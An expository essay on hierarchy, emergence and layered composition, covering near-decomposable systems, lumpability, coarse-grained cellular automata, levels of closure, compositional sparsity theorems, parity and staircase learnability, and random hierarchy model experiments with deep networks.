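For the first five hours, each room settles almost independently of the other. After that, almost the only thing still changing is the gap between the rooms, which shrinks by about one per cent an hour. Someone who knew only the two room averages at the start would predict a gap of 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 3.66 degrees, after 100 hours. The actual gap is 3.80. Most of the error comes from the beginning, when heat briefly flowed from the cooler room to the warmer one because cubicle 3 was hotter than cubicle 2, a difference the room averages don't show.

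The approximation gets worse as the wall gets thinner. If cubicles 2 and 3 move by 0.2 of their difference each hour, the room averages predict a gap of 1.07 degrees after ten hours, but the actual gap is 2.66. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) shows how the accuracy of the method depends on the strongest coupling between subsystems and on some properties of the subsystems.

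Simon admitted that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all conceivable systems, but he held that nature is full of them. He also considered another explanation for why they seem common, which is that complex systems without a hierarchy may escape our notice because we can't understand them. He allowed for exceptions within a system, such as consumption in an economy, which an economist can't treat as one more weakly linked subsystem because consumers buy from most industries. Goertzel's associative memory would probably be another exception, since every level of his hierarchy consults it.

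A stack of learned levels need not be nearly decomposable. In the simplest layered networks, every connection runs from one layer to the next. If the layers are the subsystems, all the interaction is between subsystems and none is within them, which is the reverse of what Simon's result requires. Such a network might still contain weakly linked groups of units, but each group would have to span more than one layer, and someone would have to find them.

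A higher level can also be predictable without weak links. If every cubicle exchanged heat equally with both cubicles in the other room, the room averages could be predicted exactly from the averages alone, however thin the wall, because cubicles in the same room would have the same effect on the other room.

Mathematicians call the corresponding property of random processes lumpability. A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends only on its present state, with fixed probabilities. Groups of its states form a new Markov chain if every state in a group has the same total probability of moving to each of the other groups. With three states *a*, *b* and *c*, merging *a* and *b* works only if both are equally likely to lead to *c*. If *a* leads to *c* three times in ten and *b* does so six times in ten, knowing only that the system is in "*a* or *b*" is not enough to work out the probability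 that it moves to *c* next.

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, describe lumpability as the exception. In one of their examples, which resembles Simon's building, a walker wanders over a network of communities, with strong links inside each community and weak links between them. The walker's current community predicts its next community exactly as well as its precise location does. This would still be true if the links between communities were strong, because in the example the walker's chance of moving to any given other community is the same from every location in its current one.

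### Running first or grouping first

Heat in a building is an easy case because it only evens out. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether a higher level could be predictable when the lower one looks as disorderly as anything a simple rule can produce. They used elementary cellular automata, one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

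Wolfram conjectured that most of the complicated-looking rules are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no shortcut to running them. Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that this prevents prediction only if you want to know the state of every cell. Physicists rarely want that much detail. They coarse-grain, describing a system with fewer variables that each stand for many detailed states.

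A coarse-graining of a cellular automaton needs a way of grouping cells and a new rule for the groups. Call the original rule *A*, the grouping *P* and the new rule *B*. The coarse-graining works if, for some number of steps *T* and every possible starting row *x*,

P(Aᵀ(x)) = B(P(x))

In words, running the original rule for *T* steps and then grouping gives the same row as grouping first and then running the new rule for one step. If this holds for every starting row, it also holds at every later step, so we can predict the groups without tracking the cells.

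Israeli and Goldenfeld's best example is rule 146. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 if the cell and its neighbours read 111, 100 or 001, and otherwise becomes 0. The resulting patterns look random. They divide the row into blocks of three cells and write 1 for a block that reads 111 and 0 for any other block. The row of blocks then follows rule 128, under which a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. One step of rule 128 corresponds to three steps of rule 146.

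We can check this by hand. Suppose three adjacent cells are 111 after a step of rule 146. Their values depend on five cells from the previous step, and each of the three overlapping triples in those five must have been 111, 100 or 001.

- If the first triple was 111, the second begins with 11, so it must also be 111, and so must the third.
- If the first was 100, the second begins with 00 and must be 001. The third then begins with 01, and no triple beginning with 01 produces a 1.
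- If the first was 001, the second already begins with 01.

Three 1s in a row can therefore come only from five, five only from seven, and seven only from nine. So a block is solid after three steps exactly when all nine cells in that block and its two neighbours were 1 at the start, which is what rule 128 requires.

Block size affects whether the higher level can be predicted on its own. Suppose each block has two cells and is marked 1 only when both cells are 1. The row 100001 becomes 1001 and then 11, while 000000 stays all 0s. Both starting rows give three blocks marked 0, but the first row ends as a block marked 1 and the second as a block marked 0, so no rule that uses only the blocks can predict both results.

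With blocks of three, some predictions become very easy. Under rule 146, nine solid blocks in a row, with broken blocks on either side, will shrink to seven after three steps and disappear after fifteen, whatever the broken blocks contain. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld changed the contents of one broken block and found that the difference spread through the row without limit but never showed at the level of blocks. Sensitivity to small details at one level therefore doesn't have to make the next level unpredictable.

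However, rule 128 describes only the large solid patches. In a finite ring of cells that isn't entirely solid, these patches eventually disappear. The coarse description is blank from then on, while the cells underneath can go on producing complicated patterns. Israeli and Goldenfeld also knew of no proof that rule 146 is irreducible, though it looks as if it might be.

They coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, including some at every level of apparent complexity. The coarse version never looked more complicated than the original. They failed to coarse-grain the other 16: rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, their mirror images, and the versions that swap 0 and 1. They suspected that more computing power would have helped. There are 65,534 ways to sort the possible four-cell blocks into two non-empty categories, and more than four billion ways for five-cell blocks.

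The figure of 240 overstates how easy prediction is, because some of the coarse-grainings are close to worthless. Rule 110 was the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible. It can imitate any computer program, so no general shortcut to its behaviour exists. They still coarse-grained it to rule 0, under which every cell becomes 0 after one step. This works because rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010. If we write 1 for a block with that sequence and 0 for every other block, the coarse row is all 0s from the first step onward. This correctly predicts that the sequence will not appear, but it gives no information about which of the possible sequences will.

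They also found coarse-grainings of rule 110 that discard very little. With blocks of twelve cells, they could eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks by merging them with others, without losing anything that matters in the long run. But the resulting system was as complex as the original. So a higher level can have exact rules of its own even when nobody can predict its behavior without running it.

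A more interesting case is a cellular automaton with fourteen possible values per cell, which Albert and Culik designed to imitate all others. They left some entries of the rule blank. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these with an instruction to keep the cell's current value and found a coarse version with four values in which nothing ever changes. It correctly tracks three kinds of persistent structure and leaves out the complicated activity around them. So an irreducible system can have a predictable higher level that still carries some information, although the choice of how to fill the blanks helped.

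### Three kinds of closure

A level has closure when adding detail from the levels below would not improve predictions of its future. In *Emergence*, a review of the subject across the sciences, McKenzie (2025) treats closure as the mark of a well-defined level. Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition is a version of closure for deterministic rules. Rosas and colleagues define three versions that also cover random processes.

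Informational closure concerns prediction. Let *X* be the detailed process and *Z* the coarse one, which is calculated from *X*. The coarse level is informationally closed if, however far ahead we look,

I(past of Z ; future of Z) = I(past of X ; future of Z)

Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The right-hand side can never be smaller than the left, because *X* determines *Z*. If the two sides are equal, the extra detail in *X* adds nothing to the prediction. Otherwise, the difference measures how much information the coarse level is missing, so the definition is also useful for levels that are only nearly closed.

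A level is causally closed when every difference in the detailed process that affects the coarse process's future is visible at the coarse level. To test for this, one can group the possible histories of the detailed process, putting two together when they give the same odds for everything the coarse process might do next. The histories of the coarse process are then grouped by the same rule. If the two sets of groups match one to one, the level is causally closed, and someone could control the coarse future as well as possible by setting only coarse variables. Rosas and colleagues add that this claim about control holds only when *X* includes everything relevant. Otherwise, the groups show which histories predict the same future but may not reflect causes.

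Computational closure is defined by comparing the simplest machine that could generate the detailed process with the simplest one that could generate the coarse process. Each machine's states are bins of the kind just described, based on its own process's future, and the machine moves between them with certain probabilities. The coarse level is computationally closed if merging some states of the detailed machine gives the states of the coarse one.

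Rosas and colleagues proved that informational and causal closure always occur together. They also proved that either one implies computational closure, provided the coarse description depends only on the present state of the detailed system. Computational closure does not imply the other two, as a process with four states shows. From state 1 or 3, the process moves to 1 or 2, and from state 2 or 4, it moves to 3 or 4, with equal chances in each case. *A* stands for states 1 and 2, and *B* for states 3 and 4.

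If the four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of *A*s and *B*s looks exactly like tosses of a fair coin. The simplest machine that produces such a sequence has one state, and merging all the states of any machine also leaves one state, so the level is computationally closed. But the current numbered state determines the next letter, which is *A* after 1 or 3 and *B* after 2 or 4. Knowing the state therefore gives one bit of information about the next letter at each step that the history of letters does not, so the level is neither informationally nor causally closed.

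### Levels that come from symmetry

These definitions let us check a proposed level, but they don't explain where closed levels come from. In *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, Rosas (2025) proposes that they can come from symmetries. Suppose that gas molecules occupy two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule is picked at random, and it moves to the other chamber with a fixed probability. We can predict how many molecules the left chamber will contain from only the number it contains now. Which molecules they are doesn't matter, because swapping the labels of any two leaves the rules unchanged.

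Rosas generalises this. Let *g* be any operation in a group of symmetries, such as a swap or a rotation. If a Markov process satisfies

p(g·x′ | g·x) = p(x′ | x)

for every pair of states and every such operation, then applying the operation to both the present and the next state leaves the probability of the move unchanged. Putting all the states that the operations turn into one another in the same group then gives an informationally closed level. Using only some of the operations gives finer levels, which are also closed. In the gas, someone could allow swaps only within two batches of molecules and keep a separate count for each batch. The result is a hierarchy of levels nested inside one another. Symmetry guarantees closure, but closure can also occur without it.

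Predicting only the higher level can take far less computation. Rosas considers an observer who gets noisy readings of where each molecule is and updates a probability for every possible arrangement. With 40 molecules, one update would take a very fast supercomputer about fourteen days, and with 50 it would take about 40,000 years. Tracking only the count takes a few millionths of a billionth of a second. The resulting estimate is somewhat less informed, since it also ignores which molecule each reading came from.

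Similar reasoning applies to a Hopfield network, a neural network in which every unit connects to every other and a formula sets the weights so that the network settles into one of several stored patterns. Rosas and colleagues showed in 2024 that the input to each unit depends on the other units only through a short list of numbers that measure how closely the network's current state resembles each stored pattern. These numbers are a closed level, so anyone who knows them can predict which pattern the network will recall as well as someone who knows the state of every unit.

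Rosas tested the symmetry argument on Hopfield networks of 20 by 20 units. The networks stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection, for 24 patterns in total. According to the theory, there should be a closed level for the letter regardless of its orientation, another for the letter and whether it is reflected, and several more. These levels predicted their own states 250 steps later substantially better than random groupings of the same size predicted theirs.

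This is evidence that they are good levels, but it tests only half of the definition. A direct test of closure would also make predictions from the full state of the 400 units and check that they are no better. Rosas relies on the proof for the other half.

### Closure in a learned hierarchy

These results answer part of Loosemore's argument. A system may have a higher level that is easy to predict even if nobody can predict every unit in it. Rule 146 shows how the disorder can stay below that level, so Porter's hope that a large system could stay well behaved is not absurd.

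But stacking levels does not by itself produce closure. Suppose a reading system forms words from letters and pools over capital and small letters, so that it treats "Polish" and "polish" as the same word. "Sausage" is more likely to follow the first and "the" is more likely to follow the second, so the pooled level predicts the next word less well than the letters do. The word level is therefore not closed, even though the system uses both composition and pooling. Pooling leaves a level closed only if the variants it merges have the same consequences for that level, which is again the condition for lumpability. Adding levels for phrases and sentences above the words cannot recover the lost distinction.

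A designer could choose to pool only variants that are equivalent in this sense, and training might lead a network to do the same if the task required predicting what comes next. Training a network only to name pictures is less likely to produce levels whose future can be predicted without the level below. In either case, someone has to check the particular system. Israeli and Goldenfeld could not determine closure from a rule alone and had to search for groupings that worked, even though their rules had only eight entries.

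Closure also doesn't guarantee that a level is useful. A description that puts every possible state into one category is perfectly closed. So is a level of pure random noise, since the detail below can't help predict it either. Between these and the full detail there may be several closed levels, each suited to different questions. For example, a level that predicted the topic of a language model's next paragraph would not help someone who wanted to know whether the paragraph was true.

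Rosas and colleagues have measured, in a limited sense, how well higher levels predict themselves in neural networks that store patterns. Those networks are small, and their weights come from a formula that lets the closed levels be derived on paper. Neither of the two papers reports a measurement on a large network trained by gradient descent. Rosas and colleagues cite deep learning as a striking example of how a full description of the parts can leave the higher levels obscure. They also say that applying their theory to large systems is not straightforward, because the machines they compare are hard to estimate from data. Even 400 on-off units have more than 10¹²⁰ possible combinations.

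To test a larger network, researchers would first have to guess which variables make up the higher level. The features found inside trained networks are natural candidates, but finding a feature does not show that it belongs to a closed level. The researchers would also need to train one program to predict the features' later values from their earlier ones, and another to predict them from all the network's activity. If the second program predicted better, the features would be leaving something out. Otherwise, the level might be closed, or the second program might have failed to find the relevant detail.

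Even a convincing result would apply only to the network as it was during the test. Rosas and colleagues assume that a process keeps the same statistics over time, but a network's statistics change as it continues to learn. With further training, a lower-level detail that previously had no effect could start to matter, and people relying on the higher level alone might not notice until their predictions began to fail.

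## What theorems say about the savings from layered composition

There is more mathematics on whether hierarchy reduces the resources needed for learning than on the questions about predictability and generality. For a long time it gave hierarchy little support. *Why and When Can Deep* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2016) quotes an earlier paper on learning theory that found no general argument for learning machines with many layers and called this "somewhat of a puzzle", since the cortex is strongly hierarchical. The 2016 review presents theorems that supply such an argument, provided the function to be learned has the right structure.

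### The price of many inputs

Suppose a learner has to reproduce an unknown function whose output changes no faster than its inputs do. With one input between 0 and 1, ten evenly spaced measurements are enough to get within about 0.1 everywhere. Two inputs need a ten-by-ten grid of 100 measurements, and eight inputs need 100 million. Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality. *A Perspective* (Poggio, 2026) gives the example of 1,000 inputs, fewer than a thumbnail photograph has, which would need a number of measurements written as 1 followed by 1,000 zeros.

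Smoothness softens the curse. Let *d* be the number of inputs, ε the error allowed, and *r* the number of derivatives that stay within fixed bounds. A shallow network, which has a single layer of units between input and output, needs on the order of

N_shallow ≈ (1/ε)^(d/r)

units to approximate any function of that kind. No reasonable method can do better across the whole class. Deep networks are no exception, as Poggio and Fraser (2024), in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, point out. Extra layers therefore can't lift the curse unless the function itself has some structure for them to use.

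### Seven small functions instead of one large one

The structure that Poggio and Mhaskar studied first is a binary tree. With eight inputs it looks like this:

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇( h₅(h₁(x₁,x₂), h₂(x₃,x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅,x₆), h₄(x₇,x₈)) )

Seven functions do all the work, and each takes only two inputs. A deep network with the same tree can give each of them its own small group of units. Each group faces a two-input problem, so it needs about (1/ε)^(2/r) units, and the whole network needs

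N_deep ≈ (d − 1)(1/ε)^(2/r)

For *d* = 8, *r* = 1 and ε = 0.1, the shallow formula gives 100 million units and the deep one gives 700. Both figures ignore constants.

The constants depend partly on how errors build up. If each group is wrong by up to 0.1, the groups above it receive inaccurate inputs and add errors of their own. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) bounds the total error. When no function enlarges the errors it receives, three levels can produce an error of up to 0.3, so keeping the final error below 0.1 takes about 900 units per group, or 6,300 in all. When every function can double an incoming error, the total rises to about 34,000 units. This is still far below 100 million, but the saving depends on the functions not magnifying errors much.

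The savings also depend on how rough the function is. If it has eight bounded derivatives instead of one, the shallow formula gives 10 units and the deep one about 12, so the tree saves nothing.

The network's connections also have to contain the function's tree. If swapping the two inputs of a node doesn't count as a change, there are 315 ways to place eight inputs on a balanced binary tree and 638,512,875 ways to place sixteen. A network with every possible connection contains all of these trees, but it has many more weights to set.

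None of this uses pooling. Smale and colleagues had been unsure whether a hierarchy would help without shifts and changes of scale to pool over, and the tree theorem shows that it can. Poggio and colleagues also tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained two five-layer networks whose units each took input from only a small patch of the layer below. One applied the same weights at every position, and the other learned separate weights for each. Both clearly outperformed networks in which every unit took input from the whole layer below, so most of the benefit seems to come from the small patches and not from repeated weights. The test can't confirm an exponential saving, though.

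There are also theorems about training examples, which usually matter more to a learner than units. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite statistical results in which the number of examples a deep network needs depends on how many inputs each small function takes, not on how many the whole function takes. Poggio and Fraser add that sparse connections tighten a standard bound on how much worse a network does on new inputs than on its training examples. If each unit in a layer of 900 receives 9 connections instead of 900, that layer's contribution to the bound falls to a tenth. These guarantees apply to a network that fits the data well, however it was found.

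### Folding a line

The comparison between 700 and 100 million is not quite fair, because the larger number is what a shallow network needs for the worst function of eight inputs, and that function may not be a tree. Some trees are easy for shallow networks. For example, adding eight numbers is a tree of additions, and a single unit can do it. Proving that depth helps requires finding a particular composed function that every small shallow network gets wrong.

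One theorem that Poggio and colleagues offer as evidence of these savings does not establish them. They show that, on a certain class of functions with *d* inputs, a shallow network with *N* units has an error of at least about 2^(−N/(d−1)), while a two-layer network can achieve an error of at most a constant times N^(−4/d). With eight inputs and 70 units, the first bound is about 0.001 and the second is about 0.12 times the constant. Both bounds could hold even if the shallow network were more accurate.

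The computer scientist Matus Telgarsky found a much cleaner case, which needs only one input. Take the function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as *x* goes on to 1. Two units that set negative totals to zero are enough to compute it:

m(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½)

Applying *m* to its own output folds the line again and gives two peaks. A third application gives four. After ten applications, the graph is a sawtooth with 512 peaks and 1,024 straight pieces, which a ten-layer network can compute with 20 units.

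A shallow network can't fold anything. Each unit adds at most one bend to the graph, so 1,024 pieces require at least 1,023 units. Allowing an approximation hardly helps. Suppose a shallow network of 100 units only has to classify the 1,025 points where the sawtooth touches 0 or 1 as high or low. Its graph has at most 101 pieces, so it can cross the halfway line at most 101 times, but the correct label changes 1,024 times. The network must misclassify at least 462 of the points, which is little better than guessing.

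Telgarsky's general theorem extends the argument to networks with several layers, but far fewer than the deep network that computes the function. Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir proved a related result for functions of many inputs.

The sawtooth's output is also hard to predict from an approximate input. Each fold doubles any small difference between two inputs, so after ten folds a difference of about a thousandth can change the output from 0 to 1. A person can work out the output in ten easy steps from the exact input, but can say almost nothing about it from an input known to two decimal places. Here, repeated stretching and folding makes depth efficient and also makes the output sensitive to small changes in the input.

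### Every fast program is a sparse composition

A sawtooth is an odd thing to want to learn. Poggio's case for deep networks rests on a claim about nearly everything else.

A function of *d* inputs is compositionally sparse if it is a composition of simpler functions that each take at most some fixed number of inputs, and the number of simpler functions grows no faster than some power of *d*. The tree above is an example, with seven functions of two inputs each. Poggio and Fraser state that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. A function is efficiently computable if a computer can calculate it in a number of steps that also grows no faster than some power of *d*.

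The proof turns a computer program's run into layers of small functions, one layer per step. A Turing machine, the standard simplified model of a computer, has a tape of symbols and a head that reads and rewrites one square at a time. If the record for each square includes whether the head is there and what state the head is in, then what a square holds after a step depends only on that square and its two neighbours before the step. When the tape is drawn as a new row of squares for each step, every square is a small function of three squares in the row above. A program that runs for a million steps uses at most a million or so squares, so about a trillion such functions reproduce it. Poggio notes that a more careful construction needs only about *T* log *T* functions for *T* steps, which is some 20 million here. Small groups of neural units can then replace these functions.

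A cellular automaton fits this description of layered composition almost exactly. Under rule 110, the value of a cell after 100 steps depends on 201 starting cells. A table of answers would need about 3 × 10⁶⁰ entries, but 10,000 functions of three inputs each can compute the same value. Although this composition is very sparse and orderly, rule 110 is computationally irreducible. Compositional sparsity limits the work of running a system but doesn't provide a way to get the result without running it.

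In *A Perspective*, Poggio argues from the theorem that compositional sparsity explains why deep networks escape the curse of dimensionality, why training them is manageable and why they do well on new inputs. He holds that the theory covers all AI systems because they all run on digital computers. Danhofer and colleagues, who include Poggio, consider compositional sparsity essential to a theory of "even general-intelligence".

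If some fast program could do a task, a deep network of reasonable size could do it too. Almost all possible functions of yes-or-no inputs have no fast program, but people choose tasks for networks from those that do. Since all of these tasks have fast programs, that property can't explain why networks learn some of them easily and others not at all.

The composition in the proof also has little in common with the composition in the claim about intelligence. Its levels are the successive steps of a calculation, and its units are squares on a tape, which needn't stand for anything like a letter or a word. Poggio and colleagues themselves warned in 2016 that unrolling a procedure "does not guarantee good approximation properties by deep networks". The number of levels also grows with the running time, which matters for networks of fixed depth.

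### Cheap to represent, hard to learn

The rest of Poggio's conclusion concerns learning, and cryptography supplies counterexamples. In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to construct pseudorandom functions. Anyone who holds the secret key can compute such a function quickly, so it is compositionally sparse. Without the key, no fast procedure can tell its outputs from coin tosses. A fast learner that predicted new outputs from old ones could tell them apart, because nobody can predict coin tosses. So no fast learner can predict the function's outputs, whatever kind of network it uses. This result assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern encryption needs the same assumption.

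A few hundred examples would usually be enough to single out a 128-bit key if the learner had time to try every key, but it has no fast way to search.

Danhofer and colleagues accept this and conclude that compositional sparsity is necessary for efficient representation but not sufficient for efficient learning. Poggio likewise says in his course slides, *Sparse Compositionality* (2025), that compositionally sparse Boolean functions are in general hard to learn.

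Parity is a simpler case that involves no cryptography. Each input is +1 or −1, and the output is the product of some hidden subset of the inputs. If the subset is all 50 inputs, 49 two-input multiplications compute the product. A shallow network of 50 units can also compute it, because each unit can add up its inputs and switch on at a different count of −1s. Poggio and colleagues use parity as an example of the benefit of depth, saying that a deep network can represent it with exponentially fewer units than a shallow one. That is true when the shallow network is a circuit of AND and OR gates, but not when its units can add up their inputs.

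Gradient descent still struggles to find it. Training moves each weight according to an average over the examples, and the only part of that average that depends on the target is its correlation with *g*, the amount by which the network's output would respond to a change in the weight. Any two different parities are uncorrelated when the inputs are random. It follows that the squared correlations between *g* and all the possible parities add up to a fixed amount:

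sum over all subsets S of [average of g · parity_S]² = average of g²

With 50 inputs, that amount is spread over about 10¹⁵ subsets. If the average of *g*² is 1, the typical correlation is around 3 × 10⁻⁸, and measuring it takes about 10¹⁵ examples. With fewer examples, the slope looks the same whichever subset is the right one, so it can't guide training toward that subset.

Other methods can learn parity easily. Each example gives a linear equation about which inputs belong to the subset, and a computer can solve for all 50 unknowns from slightly more than 50 examples, though this method also fails if a few of the answers are wrong. Parity is hard specifically for learners, such as deep networks, that improve by small steps, each of which has to help.

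### Showing the intermediate steps

One response to this difficulty is to change the training data. A learner that fails when it sees only 50 inputs and their final product can succeed if it also sees the running product after each input, because the task then splits into 49 small problems, each involving two numbers. Danhofer and colleagues prove more generally that a learner can acquire any efficiently computable function if it has training examples for each of the small functions that make it up. They connect this result with chain-of-thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and suggest that ordinary text contains enough worked steps to account for some of these models' reasoning.

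This reply assumes only that a fast program can compute the target, but it requires a lot from whoever supplies the data. In *A Perspective*, Poggio infers "practical learnability of the composite function" from the learnability of its parts, provided the data show what each part does. Without that condition, the statement would contradict the result on pseudorandom functions. The condition also limits how far the theorem applies to general intelligence, since nobody can write out the steps of a task that nobody yet knows how to do.

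### Staircases

Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues asked instead which functions gradient descent can learn from inputs and outputs alone. Their standard example is a sum of products in which each product adds one input to the one before:

f = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

At the start, only x₁ correlates with the output. Once a network has learned x₁, it can discover x₂, because among the examples with x₁ = 1 the output tends to be higher when x₂ is 1. Once it has both, it can discover x₃ in the same way. The staircase looks more complicated than x₁x₂x₃ alone but is far easier to learn, because with x₁x₂x₃ alone the network can't detect any of the three inputs until it has found the other two.

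In 2021 Abbe and colleagues proved that specialised deep networks, trained one layer at a time, can learn staircases in a number of steps that grows only as a power of *d*. They later introduced a measure called the leap, the largest number of new inputs that any product adds when the products are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The staircase above has a leap of 1, and x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3. They conjectured that training time grows roughly as *d* to the power of the leap, or as *d*² if the leap is 1, and proved a version of this for some functions. By this estimate, with 100 inputs, a staircase would take on the order of 10,000 steps and a lone product of five inputs would take 10 billion.

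So the target needs simpler pieces that are useful on their own and share inputs with the harder pieces. This is the closest these theorems come to the claim that hierarchy makes learning easier, and the hierarchy is in the target. The later results cover networks with only one hidden layer, so a learner can benefit from hierarchy in what it learns without having multiple levels itself.

The proofs assume independent, random inputs and shallow or heavily restricted networks, conditions that real training rarely meets. Danhofer and colleagues add that a seemingly minor assumption, such as never using the same example twice, can completely change how many examples it takes to learn a function. Experiments on artificial hierarchies measure that number directly.

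### Genericity

A staircase helps only if real tasks have one. Poggio expects that they do because of a second principle, genericity, which Poggio and Gabrieli (2026) present alongside compositional sparsity in *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*. A generic function keeps its general character when someone moves the zero point of its inputs, as in a change from Celsius to Kelvin. It also has linear terms large enough to notice, so some inputs are informative by themselves.

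The two requirements are related. The product x₁x₂x₃ has no linear term, but moving the zero point of each input by *a* turns it into

(x₁+a)(x₂+a)(x₃+a) = x₁x₂x₃ + a(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + a²(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + a³

This has every step of a staircase. The lone product was a special case that depended on putting zero in exactly one place, and there is no reason to expect that in nature. On this view, balanced parities and pseudorandom functions are designed, and learners will rarely meet them outside problems built to include them.

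The weak point is that the lower steps can be too small to detect. With *a* = 0.5, the linear terms above have a coefficient of 0.25, which is easy to detect. For a product of 50 inputs, the coefficient is 0.5⁴⁹, about two parts in a million billion, and gradient descent would do no better than it does on parity. Moving the origin guarantees that linear terms exist, but not that they are large, so that has to be assumed separately. This assumption may be stricter than necessary. By Abbe's estimate, a leap of 2 is no harder to learn than a leap of 1, so a function whose simplest pieces are pairs of inputs could still be fairly easy to learn.

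Poggio and Gabrieli describe genericity as the more conjectural of the two principles. Poggio (2026) calls both "logical inevitabilities" in the prologue of a draft book, *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning*, but in a later chapter presents genericity as a formal conjecture with ingredients still missing. To help settle the question, researchers could measure how much of the right answer simple models with few inputs capture on tasks that networks learn well, and check whether networks fail on tasks where such models capture nothing.

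### Many trees for one function

Even if a network can learn a function, we may still not know which composition it will learn. There are 135,135 different trees for multiplying eight numbers two at a time, all giving the same answer. Poggio calls sparse compositionality "very non-unique" in his slides, and Poggio and Fraser list as an open question whether training on data finds any of a function's sparse compositions. Danhofer and colleagues cite evidence that gradient descent can identify which inputs matter, but they don't know whether it also finds the small intermediate functions.

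Poggio predicts that, if the theory is right, engineers should be able to delete most of the weights in certain layers of a language model, leaving each unit with a handful of connections, and lose little accuracy. He cites reports of models that kept working after losing up to 99 per cent of their weights in some cases. The prediction is useful because it could be proved wrong, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. A network with dense weights can compute a function that has a sparse composition, and in that case the function's composition would not describe the parts of the network.

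## Experiments on artificial data with a known hierarchy

In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) measured how many examples a deep network needs to learn a hierarchy. They made the data themselves, so they could change one thing at a time. Several later papers build on their method of generating data, the random hierarchy model.

### From a label to a string

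The recipe starts from the answer and works down. A small version with two classes and two levels might use these rules:

- Class 1 becomes *ab* or *ba*, and class 2 becomes *ac* or *cb*.
- Then *a* becomes *pq* or *qr*, *b* becomes *pp* or *rq*, and *c* becomes *qp* or *rr*.

To make an example of class 1, a program picks one of the two expansions at random, say *ab*, then expands each letter, say into *pq* and *rq*. The network receives the string *pqrq* and the label 1, but never the letters *a* and *b*. It has to learn to label new strings.

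The paper calls *pq* and *qr* synonyms because both stand for *a*, and replacing one with the other never changes the class. Forming an *a* from *p* and *q* is composition, and treating *pq* and *qr* alike is pooling. A network that undoes the expansion level by level therefore does what the claim about hierarchical learning describes.

In general there are *n_c* classes and *L* levels, and each symbol has *m* synonymous expansions of *s* symbols each. The program draws the rules at random and keeps them fixed for the whole task. No two symbols share an expansion, so each string belongs to only one class. With *n_c* = *m* = 8, *s* = 2, *L* = 3 and an alphabet of eight symbols at every level, the strings are eight symbols long. Generating a string takes seven expansions with eight options each, so the eight classes contain 8 × 8⁷ = 16,777,216 possible strings in total.

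### Four thousand examples out of sixteen million

Cagnetta and colleagues mostly trained convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position. These had one more layer than the data had levels. With few examples the networks did little better than guessing. Their error then fell steeply once the training set reached about

P* ≈ n_c · m^L

examples, where the paper counts a task as learned when the error is a tenth of a guesser's. For the eight-symbol task this gives 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples, or one in every 4,096 possible inputs. A fourth level would multiply the examples needed by eight, to 32,768, and the possible inputs by nearly 17 million, to 281 trillion. Deep networks without the convolutional wiring also learned, but seemed to need about 2^L times as many examples, which is eight times as many here.

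Networks with a single hidden layer had to be trained on a sizeable fraction of all possible inputs, even to meet a much looser standard that allowed 70 per cent of the error from random guessing. That test varied the size of the alphabet but used strings of only four symbols, so it is an extrapolation that the training data needed grows exponentially with string length.

The saving in training data came from learning a hierarchy of representations, not from depth alone. In "lazy" training, which happens when the weights are scaled in a certain way, what the hidden units respond to hardly changes, and the network only learns new ways to combine their outputs. Lazy networks still made errors after training on nearly every possible input, even though their layers matched the levels of the data perfectly.

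### Finding synonyms by counting

The small example shows how a learner can discover symbols it never sees. Strings that begin with *pq* or *qr* belong to class 1 half the time. Strings that begin with *pp* or *rq* always belong to class 1, and those that begin with *qp* or *rr* never do. Just by counting these frequencies, a learner could sort the six pairs into three groups without knowing that *a*, *b* and *c* exist. It could then replace each pair with the name of its group, turning a four-letter string into a two-letter one, and repeat the counting one level up.

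In larger tasks the differences between groups are smaller, and a learner needs enough examples to tell them from chance. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated both, relative to the average count, for an alphabet of *v* symbols and *P* training examples:

real differences ≈ √(mv / m^L)

chance differences ≈ √(n_c · mv / P)

The variation caused by the rules equals the variation caused by chance when *P* = *n_c* · *m*^L, which matches the number measured in the experiments. In the eight-symbol task with 4,096 examples, a given pair of symbols occurs at a given position about eight times per class. The rules make that count vary between classes by about 35 per cent, and chance makes it vary by about the same amount. With fewer examples, the variation from chance is proportionally larger and hides the pattern.

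Gradient descent can have the same effect as counting, though the network doesn't literally keep a tally. In a simplified network that reads a single pair, the paper shows that the first training step changes the response to each pair by an amount that depends only on these counts. Synonyms have the same true counts, so with enough data they get the same response. Grouping the pairs explicitly after each step would require even fewer examples, about √n_c · m^L, or some 1,450 for the eight-symbol task. Ordinary training thus doesn't seem to use all the information in the data.

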